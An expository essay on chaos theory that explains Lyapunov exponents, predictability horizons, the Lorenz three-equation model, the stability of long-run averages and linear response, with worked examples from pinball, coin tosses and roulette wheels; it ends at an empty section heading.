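# Sensitive Dependence on Initial Conditions and the Stability of Large-Scale Averages

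## What chaos makes unpredictable and what it leaves predictable

Sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or chaos, means that two almost identical starting states of a system eventually lead to completely different outcomes. The weather is the best-known example. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular afternoon three months from now. But the city's weather records show how warm the afternoons usually get that month, how many days bring rain, and how rare frost is, and these patterns will probably hold up quite well.

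### How small differences grow

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz points out in *The Essence of Chaos* (1993) that two numbers are enough for a model pendulum, the position and speed of the bob. A trajectory is the exact sequence of states that a system passes through from one starting state, such as every position and speed of the pendulum from its release onward.

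In a deterministic system only one thing can happen next, so identical starting states give identical trajectories. Lorenz calls a system sensitively dependent when two states that are only nearly identical normally lead to states that resemble each other no more than a pair picked at random. In one of his examples, two boards start ten centimetres apart and end up ten metres apart after sliding thirty metres down a slope.

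Sensitivity by itself does not make a system chaotic. *The Butterfly Effect* (Ghys, 2012) gives the example of a rock dropped from a mountaintop. A tiny shift in its starting position may change which valley it ends up in, but once the rock stops, the possible paths stop separating. In a chaotic system, the motion continues and the paths keep separating.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between trajectories grows. A difference that starts at size δ is roughly δe^(λt) after a time t, so with an exponent of 0.23 per day, small errors double about every three days. A positive λ means chaos. To estimate λ, one follows two close trajectories, takes the logarithm of the factor by which the gap has grown, divides by the time, and averages over a long run.

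Now suppose that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the typical gap between two randomly picked states, T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than a typical state picked at random. *Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, notes that T depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on the two error sizes, because they appear inside a logarithm.

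Lorenz (1972) estimated in *Predictability* that small errors in large weather patterns double about every three days. An error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about thirty days. The gain is the same no matter how good the measurements already were.

| Initial error as a share of Δ | Horizon if errors double every three days |
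|---|---|
| One thousandth | About 30 days |
| One millionth | About 60 days |
| One billionth | About 90 days |
| One trillionth | About 120 days |

On these figures, forecasting the Chicago afternoon would require measurements of the whole atmosphere accurate to about one part in a billion. More intelligence does not remove this requirement. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that even an AI with unlimited computing power would get only logarithmic returns from reducing its initial uncertainty.

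The table also greatly overstates how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather. In the same 1972 talk, Lorenz reported that errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less and seem to produce errors in the large patterns after a day or so. Halving the errors in fine detail would then extend the forecast by hours at most, which is why weather forecasts have a limit of roughly two weeks. The formula assumes a single growth rate and small errors, but real errors grow more slowly as they approach full size. The exponent is also an average. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* (Brayshaw, 2018) uses a toy model of the atmosphere to explain that forecasts from some starting states stay good for longer than forecasts from others.

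### What different trajectories have in common

Errors eventually stop growing because the system's states stay within a limited range. Two temperature forecasts for Chicago, for example, can differ by twenty degrees but not by two hundred.

An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into and then keeps moving within. A clock pendulum's attractor is the regular swing it settles into, whether its first push was gentle or firm. The attractor of a chaotic system is much more intricate (the one for Lorenz's three-equation model looks like a pair of wings), but trajectories from different starting states still end up on it, though they move around it in a different order. Some chaotic systems have no attractor. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) explains that systems without friction cannot have one because their motion preserves the volume that a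 cloud of possible states takes up.

The long-run distribution is the share of time that a system spends in each region of its possible states. For Chicago, it would include the share of July afternoons above 30 degrees. Mathematicians call it an invariant measure, and Ghys explains that for a useful one, the average of any quantity that varies continuously with the state must approach the value the distribution gives as the trajectory gets longer. This must hold for a whole volume of starting states rather than just a few special ones. In the 1970s Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen proved that every system in one important mathematical class has a finite number of these distributions, which together account for practically every starting state. If a system has more than one, the starting state determines which one it follows, so the averages depend on the start too.

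Unstable trajectories can produce stable statistics because they stretch small differences into large ones. This stretching makes a single outcome hard to predict, but it also makes the odds reliable, as Henri Poincaré explained in 1908 in a passage Ghys quotes. Suppose that a difference of one inch in the cause makes a difference of one mile in the effect, and that a gambler wins whenever the effect lands in an even-numbered mile. He then wins whenever the cause falls in an even-numbered inch. If the cause varies smoothly over a great many inches, about half of them are even-numbered, so his chance of winning is about one half, and the exact shape of the variation hardly matters.

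An aggregate is a sum or average over many parts, a long time or many events, such as a month's total rainfall. An ensemble is a set of runs of one model that differ only slightly in their starting states. Weather services typically ran about fifty at a time when Brayshaw wrote, and forecasters use the spread among the runs to judge how far to trust the result. All fifty runs may give different weather for one distant afternoon while their averages over many years stay close together.

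In a 1972 talk, Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur over the years, and at most change the order in which they occur. Ghys considers this the real message of the talk, and harder to explain than the butterfly effect. Lorenz did not prove the claim, and whether it holds has to be checked for each system.

### Two kinds of prediction

The two Chicago forecasts are different kinds of prediction. The first kind predicts which state will follow from a measured starting state. The second kind predicts the system's statistics from the conditions it runs under, such as the strength of sunlight or the composition of the air. Chaos limits the first kind directly, because measurements of the starting state are never exact. The second kind does not need an exact starting state, as long as the system has only one long-run distribution.

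The distinction comes from Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, whose example of the second kind was the effect on the climate of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists call an outside influence of this sort a forcing. (Lorenz drew the line a little differently. He was writing about climate, so his first kind already concerned statistics, namely how those of one period would differ from those of the next. Later writers, Brayshaw among them, use the term for ordinary weather forecasts as well.)

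Many practical forecasts use both current conditions and long-run averages. Today's winds don't help predict the weather three months ahead, but the ocean's present surface temperature may, because it changes slowly. Lorenz suggested predicting the state of the ocean and then forecasting the weather that usually goes with it, instead of relying on the average of all years. He also noted that weather varies so much under any one ocean pattern that the difference between two patterns' averages is hard to detect in a small sample.

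Averaging an irregular series does not make it regular, so Lorenz expected that climatic averages, too, would be predictable only for a limited time. He supposed that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also concluded that the more predictable a climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If the coming century is predictably unusual, simulating that century alone is a poor guide to the long-run statistics, so the simulation has to run for longer.

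### From Poincaré to the butterfly

According to *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), scientists until the 19th century assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in 1876 that this sometimes fails, as when a small movement of railway points sends one train into another. In 1890, Poincaré found extremely tangled motion while studying three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Writing about weather in 1908, he said that a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point could determine which country a cyclone strikes (translated in Ruelle, 2014, *Early chaos theory*). The physicist W. S. Franklin had already written in 1898 that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might turn a storm from Philadelphia to New York (Hilborn, 2004, *Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers*).

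In a paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He contrasted this with digital computers, whose distinct states keep small physical errors from growing, so that reasonably accurate knowledge of the machine now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it many steps later. Computers are both deterministic and complex, so these two properties are not enough to make a system chaotic.

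Lorenz came across the effect by accident in 1961 (retold in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, Campbell, 2025). To repeat part of a weather simulation, he typed in .506 from a printout, but the computer had held .506127. About an hour later, the machine had simulated two months of weather that did not match the first run. The size of the initial error, about one part in four thousand, fits the theory. An error that small takes twelve doublings to reach full size, or 48 days at the four-day doubling time Lorenz later gave for very simple models.

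Lorenz's early writing used a sea gull rather than a butterfly. Hilborn found that Philip Merilees, who organised the 1972 session, made up the title about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas while Lorenz was abroad, partly for the alliteration. Researchers disagree about how much credit Lorenz deserves. Motter and Campbell date the birth of the field to his 1963 paper. Ruelle objects that Poincaré knew of the effect fifty years earlier, and thinks Lorenz's main contribution was showing what computers could do for models of the atmosphere.

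Scientists also disagree about whether a real butterfly could set off a tornado. Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* presents the argument that it could not, because friction between molecules damps out such a small motion. Even if that is right, long-range forecasts are still unreliable, because weather stations miss far larger disturbances, including, as Lorenz noted, entire thunderstorms.

### What can hold an aggregate steady

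There are at least four reasons why an aggregate might barely change while every detail beneath it does, and they do not all apply to the same systems. One is that the aggregate averages over many parts. If N parts vary independently, the typical fluctuation of their average is proportional to 1/√N, so the average of a trillion parts fluctuates a million times less than a single part. This depends heavily on independence, because the fluctuations of parts that all move together do not cancel out.

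Molecules in a perfectly insulated box can pass energy to one another in any order, but their collisions cannot change the total energy. This conservation law holds for three molecules as well as for a trillion because, unlike the stability of an average, it doesn't depend on fluctuations canceling out.

Averaging one system over a long time can give a stable result, just as averaging over many parts does. If the weather has little connection with the weather a few weeks earlier, thirty years provide several hundred nearly independent samples. But the average settles only if the system visits all its usual states within those years. Heninger and Johnson name two ways this can fail. The statistics may themselves drift unpredictably, or the system may be multistable, meaning that it has two or more lasting regimes under the same outside conditions.

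Finally, an aggregate may be steady just because errors in it grow slowly. Lorenz remarked that "the next ice age will not have begun" is an excellent forecast for a century ahead. It is very likely to be right because ice sheets change slowly, but such a forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches.

This matters for a proposal in AI safety called the impact penalty, a term in an AI's objective that lowers its score the more it changes the world relative to a baseline, usually what would happen if the AI did nothing. Almost anything a machine does disturbs the air slightly, so a penalty on every difference from the baseline could count months of altered weather against even a harmless action. A usable penalty would need to measure quantities that respond to large, deliberate interventions but barely change under accidental disturbances.

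## Lorenz's three-equation model

Lorenz's best-known system has only three variables. Its exact state soon becomes unpredictable, but its averages over long periods are very steady. Lorenz took the equations in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) from Barry Saltzman, who had simulated a layer of fluid warmed from below. In some of Saltzman's runs, all but three variables died away, and those three kept fluctuating irregularly.

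### The equations and the first run

The fluid lies between a warm plate below and a cool plate above. If the temperature difference is large enough, warm fluid rises, cools at the top and sinks again, so the layer turns over in rolls. Lorenz described this motion with three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The variable x is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction the rolls turn. The variable y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The more heat the fluid carries upward, the larger z tends to be.

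The other three letters are parameters, which stay fixed during a run. σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal diffusivity, and β depends on the width of the rolls. ρ, which Lorenz wrote as r, is the strength of the heating as a multiple of the level at which the fluid starts to move. Lorenz chose σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28, which are still the standard values.

With these values the model has three steady states. In one the fluid is at rest. In the other two it turns steadily in one direction or the other, with z equal to 27. None of them lasts, because steady turning becomes unstable once ρ passes 24.74, and the slightest disturbance then grows. (Lorenz warned that three variables are too few to describe a real fluid under strong heating, so the model is a demonstration of chaos rather than a theory of convection.)

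Lorenz started his run close to the state of rest and advanced it in steps of 0.01 time units. His computer, a Royal McBee LGP-30, took about a second per step. For about the first 16 time units, the flow mostly oscillated around one of the steady states, with slowly growing swings. Then it reversed direction and kept reversing, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after several. The loops around the two steady states form the two wings of the attractor.

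### Why nearby trajectories separate

Lorenz gave a general argument that a trajectory that stays within limits but never settles into repetition must be unstable, at least once the effects of its start have died away. Such a trajectory eventually comes back very close to a state it has already visited. If small differences stayed small, it would nearly repeat its earlier course from then on. Lorenz concluded that forecasters cannot predict the very distant weather precisely unless they know the present exactly. He could not say whether "very distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

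Lorenz also found the instability in his numerical solution. The variable z peaks once on every loop, and he plotted the height of each peak against that of the next. The points fell on a narrow, tent-shaped curve, so the height of one peak was enough to predict the next. But both sides of the tent seemed to be steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, which means that a small difference between two peaks grows by the next loop. In an idealised tent with straight sides, the difference doubles on every loop.

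Friction shrinks the volume of a small cloud of starting states even as the cloud stretches. Lorenz calculated that the volume falls to 0.00007 of its original value in a single loop. The cloud therefore becomes longer and much flatter, and eventually spreads over a surface with infinitely many thin layers. Lorenz acknowledged that his evidence was numerical and not a proof, but mathematicians have since proved that the attractor exists.

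### Two runs that differ by a millionth

Suppose two runs on the attractor start one millionth of a unit apart in x. Determining when they become unrelated requires knowing how far apart two randomly picked states usually are.

Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, followed one chaotic trajectory for ten million time units and found that z averaged 23.55. Other averages follow from this one without further simulation. Because z stays within limits, the long-run average of dz/dt is zero, so the third equation makes the average of xy equal to β times the average of z. The same reasoning applied to x² shows that the averages of x² and xy are equal. The average of x² is therefore 8/3 × 23.55, or about 62.8. Since x averages zero, its standard deviation is about 7.9, and two random states typically differ by about 11 units in x. A similar relation in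 Goluskin's paper implies that the standard deviation of z is at most 9.

The gap between the runs thus has to grow about 11 million times. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, measured a growth rate of 0.933 per time unit for values of ρ between 25 and 30, which agrees with earlier calculations of the Lyapunov exponent. The time required is

T = ln(11,000,000) / 0.933 ≈ 17 time units

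In practice it takes slightly longer because growth slows near the end. Goluskin's trajectory made more than 13 million loops, so one loop takes about three quarters of a time unit, and the two runs stay similar for about 23 loops. At this rate the gap roughly doubles on each loop, just as it does in Lorenz's idealised tent. Starting the runs a thousand times closer together would add only seven time units. (This simple arithmetic works because small errors in the model grow at the same rate whatever their size. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that this is not true of systems with many scales of motion.)

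### Why their averages agree

After 17 time units, the state of one run can't be used to predict the state of the other. But Goluskin notes that every chaotic trajectory has the same long-run averages if the attractor is ergodic, meaning that a single trajectory visits all of it in the right proportions. Both runs' averages would then approach 23.55.

Lea and colleagues compared the averages of z from two different starting states and found that the gap between them shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the length of the run, so a run one hundred times as long reduces the gap to a tenth. The same square-root rule applies to the average of many independent parts.

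Some starting states are exceptions. A run that starts exactly at steady turning stays there, and its average z is 27. The model also has infinitely many repeating orbits, which have averages of their own. But these orbits are all unstable, and the starting states that lead to them or to the steady states take up no volume, so a randomly chosen start has practically no chance of being one of them. Mathematicians have proved that no trajectory can have an average z above 27.

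Larger models behave similarly. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) uses a later Lorenz model with both large and small scales of motion. Disturbing the starting states made the runs diverge sooner but did not increase the variance in the long run.

### Changing the heating instead of the start

Turning up the heating, ρ, is a forcing that changes the averages. Lea and colleagues computed the average of z at closely spaced values of ρ. In their longest runs, of about 131 time units, the average rose almost in a straight line, by 0.96 for each unit of ρ, and the starting state made almost no difference. *Periodic Shadowing Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems* (2018) reports a slope of about 1.017, using another method. The two slopes need not match exactly, since Lea and colleagues fitted one line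 to a wide range of ρ. With either slope, raising ρ from 28 to 29 should raise the average from 23.55 to about 24.5. A slope near 1 also fits the model's geometry, because the steady states at the centres of the two wings lie at z = ρ − 1 and so rise by exactly one unit for each unit of ρ.

Short runs can hide this shift. When Lea and colleagues raised ρ from 57 to 57.175 in runs of about two time units, the average of z fell. The change in ρ put the second run on a different path, and chance variation between the two paths outweighed the small upward shift. A longer run or a larger change in ρ makes the shift easier to detect. Because of the 1/√t rule, detecting a shift one tenth as large takes a run one hundred times as long.

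Differentiating along a single trajectory, instead of comparing two runs, fails badly as a way to find how the average of z changes with ρ in a chaotic system. The method calculates how an infinitesimal change in ρ would alter the trajectory at each moment, then averages the effect on z. Engineers and climate scientists like it because one version, the adjoint method, gives the effects of many parameters at once. The true slope of average z against ρ is about 1, but Lea and colleagues obtained slopes of up to about 10,000 in either direction for runs of two time units, and around 10^100 for their longest runs.

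Two real runs can only get as far apart as the attractor is wide. The calculation treats the change as infinitesimal, so it never reaches that limit, and the computed effect grows as e^(λt) for as long as the run lasts. Averaging over time does not remove this growth.

The result is correct as a derivative, but it describes the wrong thing. For a fixed starting state, the graph of average z against ρ is a nearly straight line covered in tiny ripples. A longer run makes the ripples lower but packs them much closer together, so they become steeper. A simple function with the same property is

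f(ρ) = ρ + sin(n²ρ)/n

As n grows, the height of the ripples shrinks towards zero and the function approaches a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative, 1 + n cos(n²ρ), oscillates over an ever wider range. Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012), in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*, note that a derivative of 10^50 describes the graph only over intervals narrower than 10^−50, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent.

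Lea and colleagues suggested that the infinitely long average might have no slope at any point, like certain curves that are continuous but jagged at every scale. Derivatives that grow without bound are not enough to show this, because the derivatives of the rippled function also grow without bound even though its limit is a straight line.

### Better ways to compute the response

The most reliable method, though also the crudest, is to run the model again with a noticeably different ρ and compare the averages. Each parameter needs a separate run, which takes a lot of computing time in a large model, but the method also works in systems much bigger than Lorenz's. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* applies both this method and the adjoint method to a simulated wind-driven ocean. Comparing runs gave a stable answer whether or not the flow was chaotic,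 while the adjoint method failed in the chaotic case.

Lea and colleagues also tried averaging the derivatives from many short stretches of trajectory. With 299 stretches of 0.44 time units each, the answers scattered by about 10% around the right slope. If the stretches are too long, the derivatives explode, and if they are too short, the change in ρ has no time to take full effect. Lea and colleagues saw the second problem in an earlier climate study, which used a ten-day simulation to estimate the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Its estimate was 0.12 degrees, while models in which the sea surface had time to warm gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. A complex climate model has many timescales, so it may have no suitable stretch length.

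Wang and colleagues instead used a method called least squares shadowing. Since the long-run average does not depend on the starting state, the two trajectories don't have to start from the same place. The method takes a trajectory at the old value of ρ and finds the trajectory at the new value that stays closest to it, allowing one to run slightly faster or slower than the other. The difference between the two does not grow exponentially, so its effect on z gives a sensible slope. In the Lorenz model, runs of only 50 time units gave consistent slopes near ρ = 28, with an error that shrank as one over the square root of the run's length.

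This saves a lot of computing. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016) varies ρ between 27 and 29 and shows that, without such a method, the attractor's shift becomes visible only after a long time and with millions of trajectories. Wang (2013), in *Convergence of the least squares shadowing method*, proved that the computed slope approaches the true one, but only for hyperbolic systems, in which nearby trajectories separate or converge in an especially orderly way.

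### Where averages jump

The straight line does not continue for all values of ρ. Between 24.06 and 24.74, both steady turning and chaos are possible, depending on the starting state. In steady turning near the top of this range, z stays at about 23.7. Just above 24.74 only chaos remains, and extending the line down from ρ = 28 suggests that the average there is only about 20. Slightly stronger heating can therefore lower the average by more than three units. Lea and colleagues found more jumps above ρ = 90, where the model switches between chaos and repeating cycles.

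Such jumps are far more common in the logistic map, a one-line model in which each value of x determines the next:

next x = a·x(1 − x)

When the parameter a is 4, almost every starting value of x between 0 and 1 leads to chaos with a long-run average of exactly one half. But for some values of a just below 4, almost every starting value eventually leads to a repeating cycle. In one family of these cycles, x goes from one half almost to 1, drops almost to 0, and then grows by a factor of about four per step until it returns to one half. The closer a is to 4, the lower x drops and the more steps it spends near zero, which pulls the average down.

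| How far a lies below 4 | Long-run behaviour | Long-run average of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chaos | 0.50 |
| 0.0097 | Cycle of 5 values | 0.34 |
| 0.0000094 | Cycle of 10 values | 0.17 |
| 0.000000000009 | Cycle of 20 values | 0.08 |

Changing a by less than one part in 400,000 therefore cuts the average by two thirds, and even smaller changes can bring it closer to zero. Values of a that give chaos lie between these values, so the average jumps up and down endlessly as a approaches 4 and has no slope there.

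The jumps can be hard to see in practice, however. With the cycle of ten values, x typically behaves chaotically for about half a million steps before it lands close enough to the cycle to stay there. Over a shorter run, the average would still be near one half.

### When averages respond smoothly

Mathematicians say that a system has linear response if its long-run averages change smoothly with a parameter, so that a small enough change in the parameter produces a proportional change in the averages. Baladi (2014), in *Linear response, or else*, surveys what they know about this. The central positive result is Ruelle's. He proved that linear response holds for smooth, uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which small differences grow in some directions and shrink in the others, always at no less than some fixed rate. His formula for the slope is

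slope of the average of φ = Σ ⟨X · ∇(φ∘f^j)⟩, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here φ is the measured quantity, f advances the system by one step, and X is the small push that the parameter change adds at each step. The angle brackets stand for an average over the long-run distribution. Each term is the average effect of a push on φ after j steps.

The formula also shows why the single-trajectory calculation diverges. Along one trajectory, the effect of a push grows exponentially with j. Across the whole distribution, some pushes raise φ and others lower it, and these effects cancel so closely that the terms shrink exponentially and the sum is finite. In a single long run, the growing effects remain because the latest and largest of them have not yet cancelled.

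Ruelle's theorem does not cover the logistic map, whose graph is flat at x = 1/2. Differences between values near that point shrink, which makes stable cycles possible. The theorem does not strictly cover the Lorenz model either. Wang and colleagues describe its attractor as only "quasi-hyperbolic" near ρ = 28 and as non-hyperbolic above 31, although their method still gave useful slopes there. The evidence for a smooth response in the Lorenz model is therefore mostly numerical.

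Removing the flat spot does not guarantee a smooth response. Baladi and Smania (2007), in *Linear response formula for piecewise expanding unimodal maps*, studied maps with a single peak that stretch differences everywhere, such as Lorenz's idealised tent. They found that linear response holds only if the parameter change preserves, to a first approximation, the order in which trajectories visit the two sides of the peak. Otherwise the average can change by more than any fixed multiple of the change in the parameter. Baladi and Smania (2010), in *Linear response for smooth deformations of generic nonuniformly hyperbolic unimodal maps*, proved that even smooth maps with a flat peak can respond smoothly if the parameter change preserves this order, although an arbitrary change usually does not preserve it.

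These results seem to conflict with scientific practice, since researchers in many fields assume linear response and get good predictions. Wormell and Gottwald (2018) offer an explanation in *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems*. In their model, a few large-scale variables are weakly connected to a great many small chaotic parts with varying properties. They showed that the large-scale variables can have linear response even if none of the parts does. Roughly speaking, different parts jump at different values of the parameter. If one part in a million jumps, the overall average barely moves, and the many tiny jumps add up to a smooth curve.

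Wormell and Gottwald (2019), in *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, identified a second mechanism, in systems whose parts affect one another through their common average. When the number of parts is large but finite, the average's slight fluctuations act on each part like random noise. This smooths the response, much as a little noise would keep the logistic map from staying in one of its very narrow cycles. However, they also found a case in which each part responds smoothly on its own but the average of infinitely many connected parts does not, because the connections give the average complicated dynamics of its own.

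## Pinball and coin tosses

Pinball is a chaotic mechanical system, and school geometry is enough to calculate how fast errors grow in it. Heninger (2023) used the game in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* to argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger reduces the game to three disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is L. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball moves at constant speed, changing direction only when it hits a disk. The player's goal is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

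Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. If the path shifts sideways by a tiny amount db, the ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle. The change is

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so this turns its outgoing path by twice as much, 2dθ. By the time the original and shifted balls have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the angle between their paths has opened a gap of

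2L dθ = (2L/R) × db / cos θ

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, that is a factor of 5, and glancing bounces multiply it by more. (Heninger leaves out the gap that the balls already had before the bounce. Including it raises the factor to 6.)

An atom is about 10^−10 metres wide. Over twelve bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows that large after three or four bounces. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might out-predict humans at eight bounces, but by the same arithmetic it would need to know the ball's position to about 50 nanometres.

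Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. The quantum limit is far smaller for something as heavy as a pinball. A calculation described below puts it at about 5 × 10^−17 metres for a billiard ball, which would allow about 21 bounces instead of 12. Twelve bounces is therefore a practical limit, and a generous one, because no real machine comes close to atomic precision.

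### Does this limit a player's skill?

Heninger concludes that players who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Commenters on the essay objected that this doesn't follow, because controlling a ball is different from forecasting it. Expert players can keep a ball in play for a very long time. Heninger explains in the same essay that they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, mostly avoiding the chaotic part of the table.

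The objection is right about skill in general. The twelve-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. If a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and correct its path after every bounce, the error would grow only to about half a millimetre before the next correction. Sensitivity helps such a player, because a tiny push has a large effect a few bounces later. Engineers use similar fast corrections to hold unstable plasmas in place in fusion experiments, without forecasting the plasma far ahead.

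Heninger's argument holds where nobody can intervene in time. There are no flippers between the three disks, so a player who can only launch the ball faces a limit on the number of bounces, and more intelligence would barely raise it. But the limit comes from the available controls as well as from chaos, so the calculation can't show how well an intelligent player would do at pinball as a whole.

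### Quantum uncertainty in billiards and bumper cars

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, used similar geometry to ask where everyday randomness comes from. They modelled several systems as collections of balls with radius r and mass m, which move at an average speed v and travel an average distance l between collisions. Even with perfect equipment, quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty in how far off-centre two balls will collide. Its smallest possible value is

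Δb = 2√(ħl / mv)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, which is the pinball factor with the earlier gap included. The number of collisions before it reaches the size of a ball is

n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

After that many collisions, quantum uncertainty alone is enough to make it unclear which ball will be hit next.

| System | Smallest starting uncertainty (metres) | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
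|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 5.1 × 10^−17 | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10^−18 | 5 times | 25 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10^−10 | 4.6 times | Less than 1 |
| Air | 2.9 × 10^−9 | About 4,000 times | Less than 1 |

Billiard balls reach the limit sooner than bumper cars mainly because they travel much further between collisions relative to their size. In both systems, ordinary errors matter long before quantum ones. If a billiard shot is off by a tenth of a millimetre, the same formula gives fewer than two collisions before the limit. The bumper-car figure ignores steering.

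Albrecht and Phillips need a longer argument to trace the outcome of a coin toss to quantum uncertainty. The nerve signals that trigger a toss vary in timing by about a millisecond. Other researchers have suggested that this variation arises because water molecules jostle the proteins that form channels in nerve cells, making the channels open and close at random. Since the table suggests that quantum uncertainty dominates the motion of water molecules, Albrecht and Phillips infer that the timing is random for quantum reasons too. They then estimate that errors in the timing of the toss and the catch change the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

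This estimate depends on some unusual numbers. The coin is one centimetre across, the hand moves upward at 5 metres per second, and the flip adds another 5. Such a coin would rise about five metres and turn about 640 times a second. For a coin 2.4 cm across that rises 30 cm, with the hand and the flip contributing equally, the same formula gives an uncertainty of only about a twentieth of a turn. The formula leaves out variation in the strength of the flip, which would add to this uncertainty. Albrecht and Phillips say they have probably neglected significant factors, and call the result a "plausibility argument".

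Albrecht and Phillips also make a much broader claim, that every successful use of probability to describe physical randomness has a quantum origin. The table shows that quantum uncertainty would be large enough to randomise some systems, but it doesn't establish this broader claim, because other sources of variation might randomise them first. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested bets on the millionth digit of π, which is fixed by mathematics, as a possible counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness in such a bet lies in how someone chooses which digit to bet on. We can explain why frequencies are steady without settling this dispute, because the explanation requires only that the starting states vary, for whatever reason.

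### Why about half the spins come up red

The general version of Poincaré's argument about the gambler and the even-numbered miles is called the method of arbitrary functions, because it works for almost any function that describes how the starting states vary. *Less is Different* (2011) traces the idea to an 1886 book by Johannes von Kries and explains how Poincaré turned it into a theorem.

A wheel has many narrow sectors of equal width, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer beside it. The starting speed determines where the wheel stops. As the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black, so the possible speeds form narrow red and black bands. The person spinning the wheel may favour some speeds, but if the likelihood changes gradually from one speed to the next, each red band is about as likely as the black band next to it. If the likelihoods within each pair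 differ by no more than 2%, red must come up between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, whether the person usually spins fast or slowly.

Poincaré's version concerns the position where the wheel stops. Let f be the probability density of each stopping angle, and suppose that its slope is never steeper than M. With N sectors, each is 2π/N wide, so the density changes by at most 2πM/N from a point in one sector to the matching point in the next. The probabilities of two neighbouring sectors therefore differ by at most M(2π/N)². Adding up the N/2 pairs and halving the total difference gives

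|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ π²M/N

A badly unbalanced wheel might have f = (1 + cos x)/2π. It stops at its most likely point twice as often as a fair wheel would, and never exactly at the opposite point. By the formula, red comes up between 46.9% and 53.1% of the time with 50 sectors, and between 49.7% and 50.3% with 500. These are worst-case bounds, and for this wheel the probability of red is exactly one half.

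A casino cannot keep adding sectors, but spinning the wheel faster has a similar effect. At higher speeds a smaller change in speed moves the stopping point by one sector, so the bands become narrower. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf proved that, as the speed increases without limit, every stopping angle becomes equally likely, even on an unbalanced wheel. *Less is Different* suggests that with about 50 sectors and 5 to 15 turns a second, the chances of red and black are so nearly equal that gamblers cannot tell the difference.

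Joseph Keller applied the same reasoning to a coin that spins end over end. Its upward speed u and rate of spin ω determine the result, so the bands become stripes on a graph of u against ω. If a coin turns twenty times in the air, a change of 2.5% in either adds or removes half a turn and reverses the result. The stripes become narrower as speed and spin increase. Mahadevan and Yong note in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that even this idealised coin is exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

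Neither the wheel nor the coin is chaotic in the strict sense. The effect of a small difference in spin grows only in proportion to the number of turns, and it stops growing when the wheel stops or someone catches the coin. The method of arbitrary functions requires narrow bands of starting states, which can form without exponential growth, although chaos produces them quickly. In Heninger's game, each bounce makes the range of starting positions that lead to a particular sequence of disks at least five times narrower.

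### From single spins to large populations

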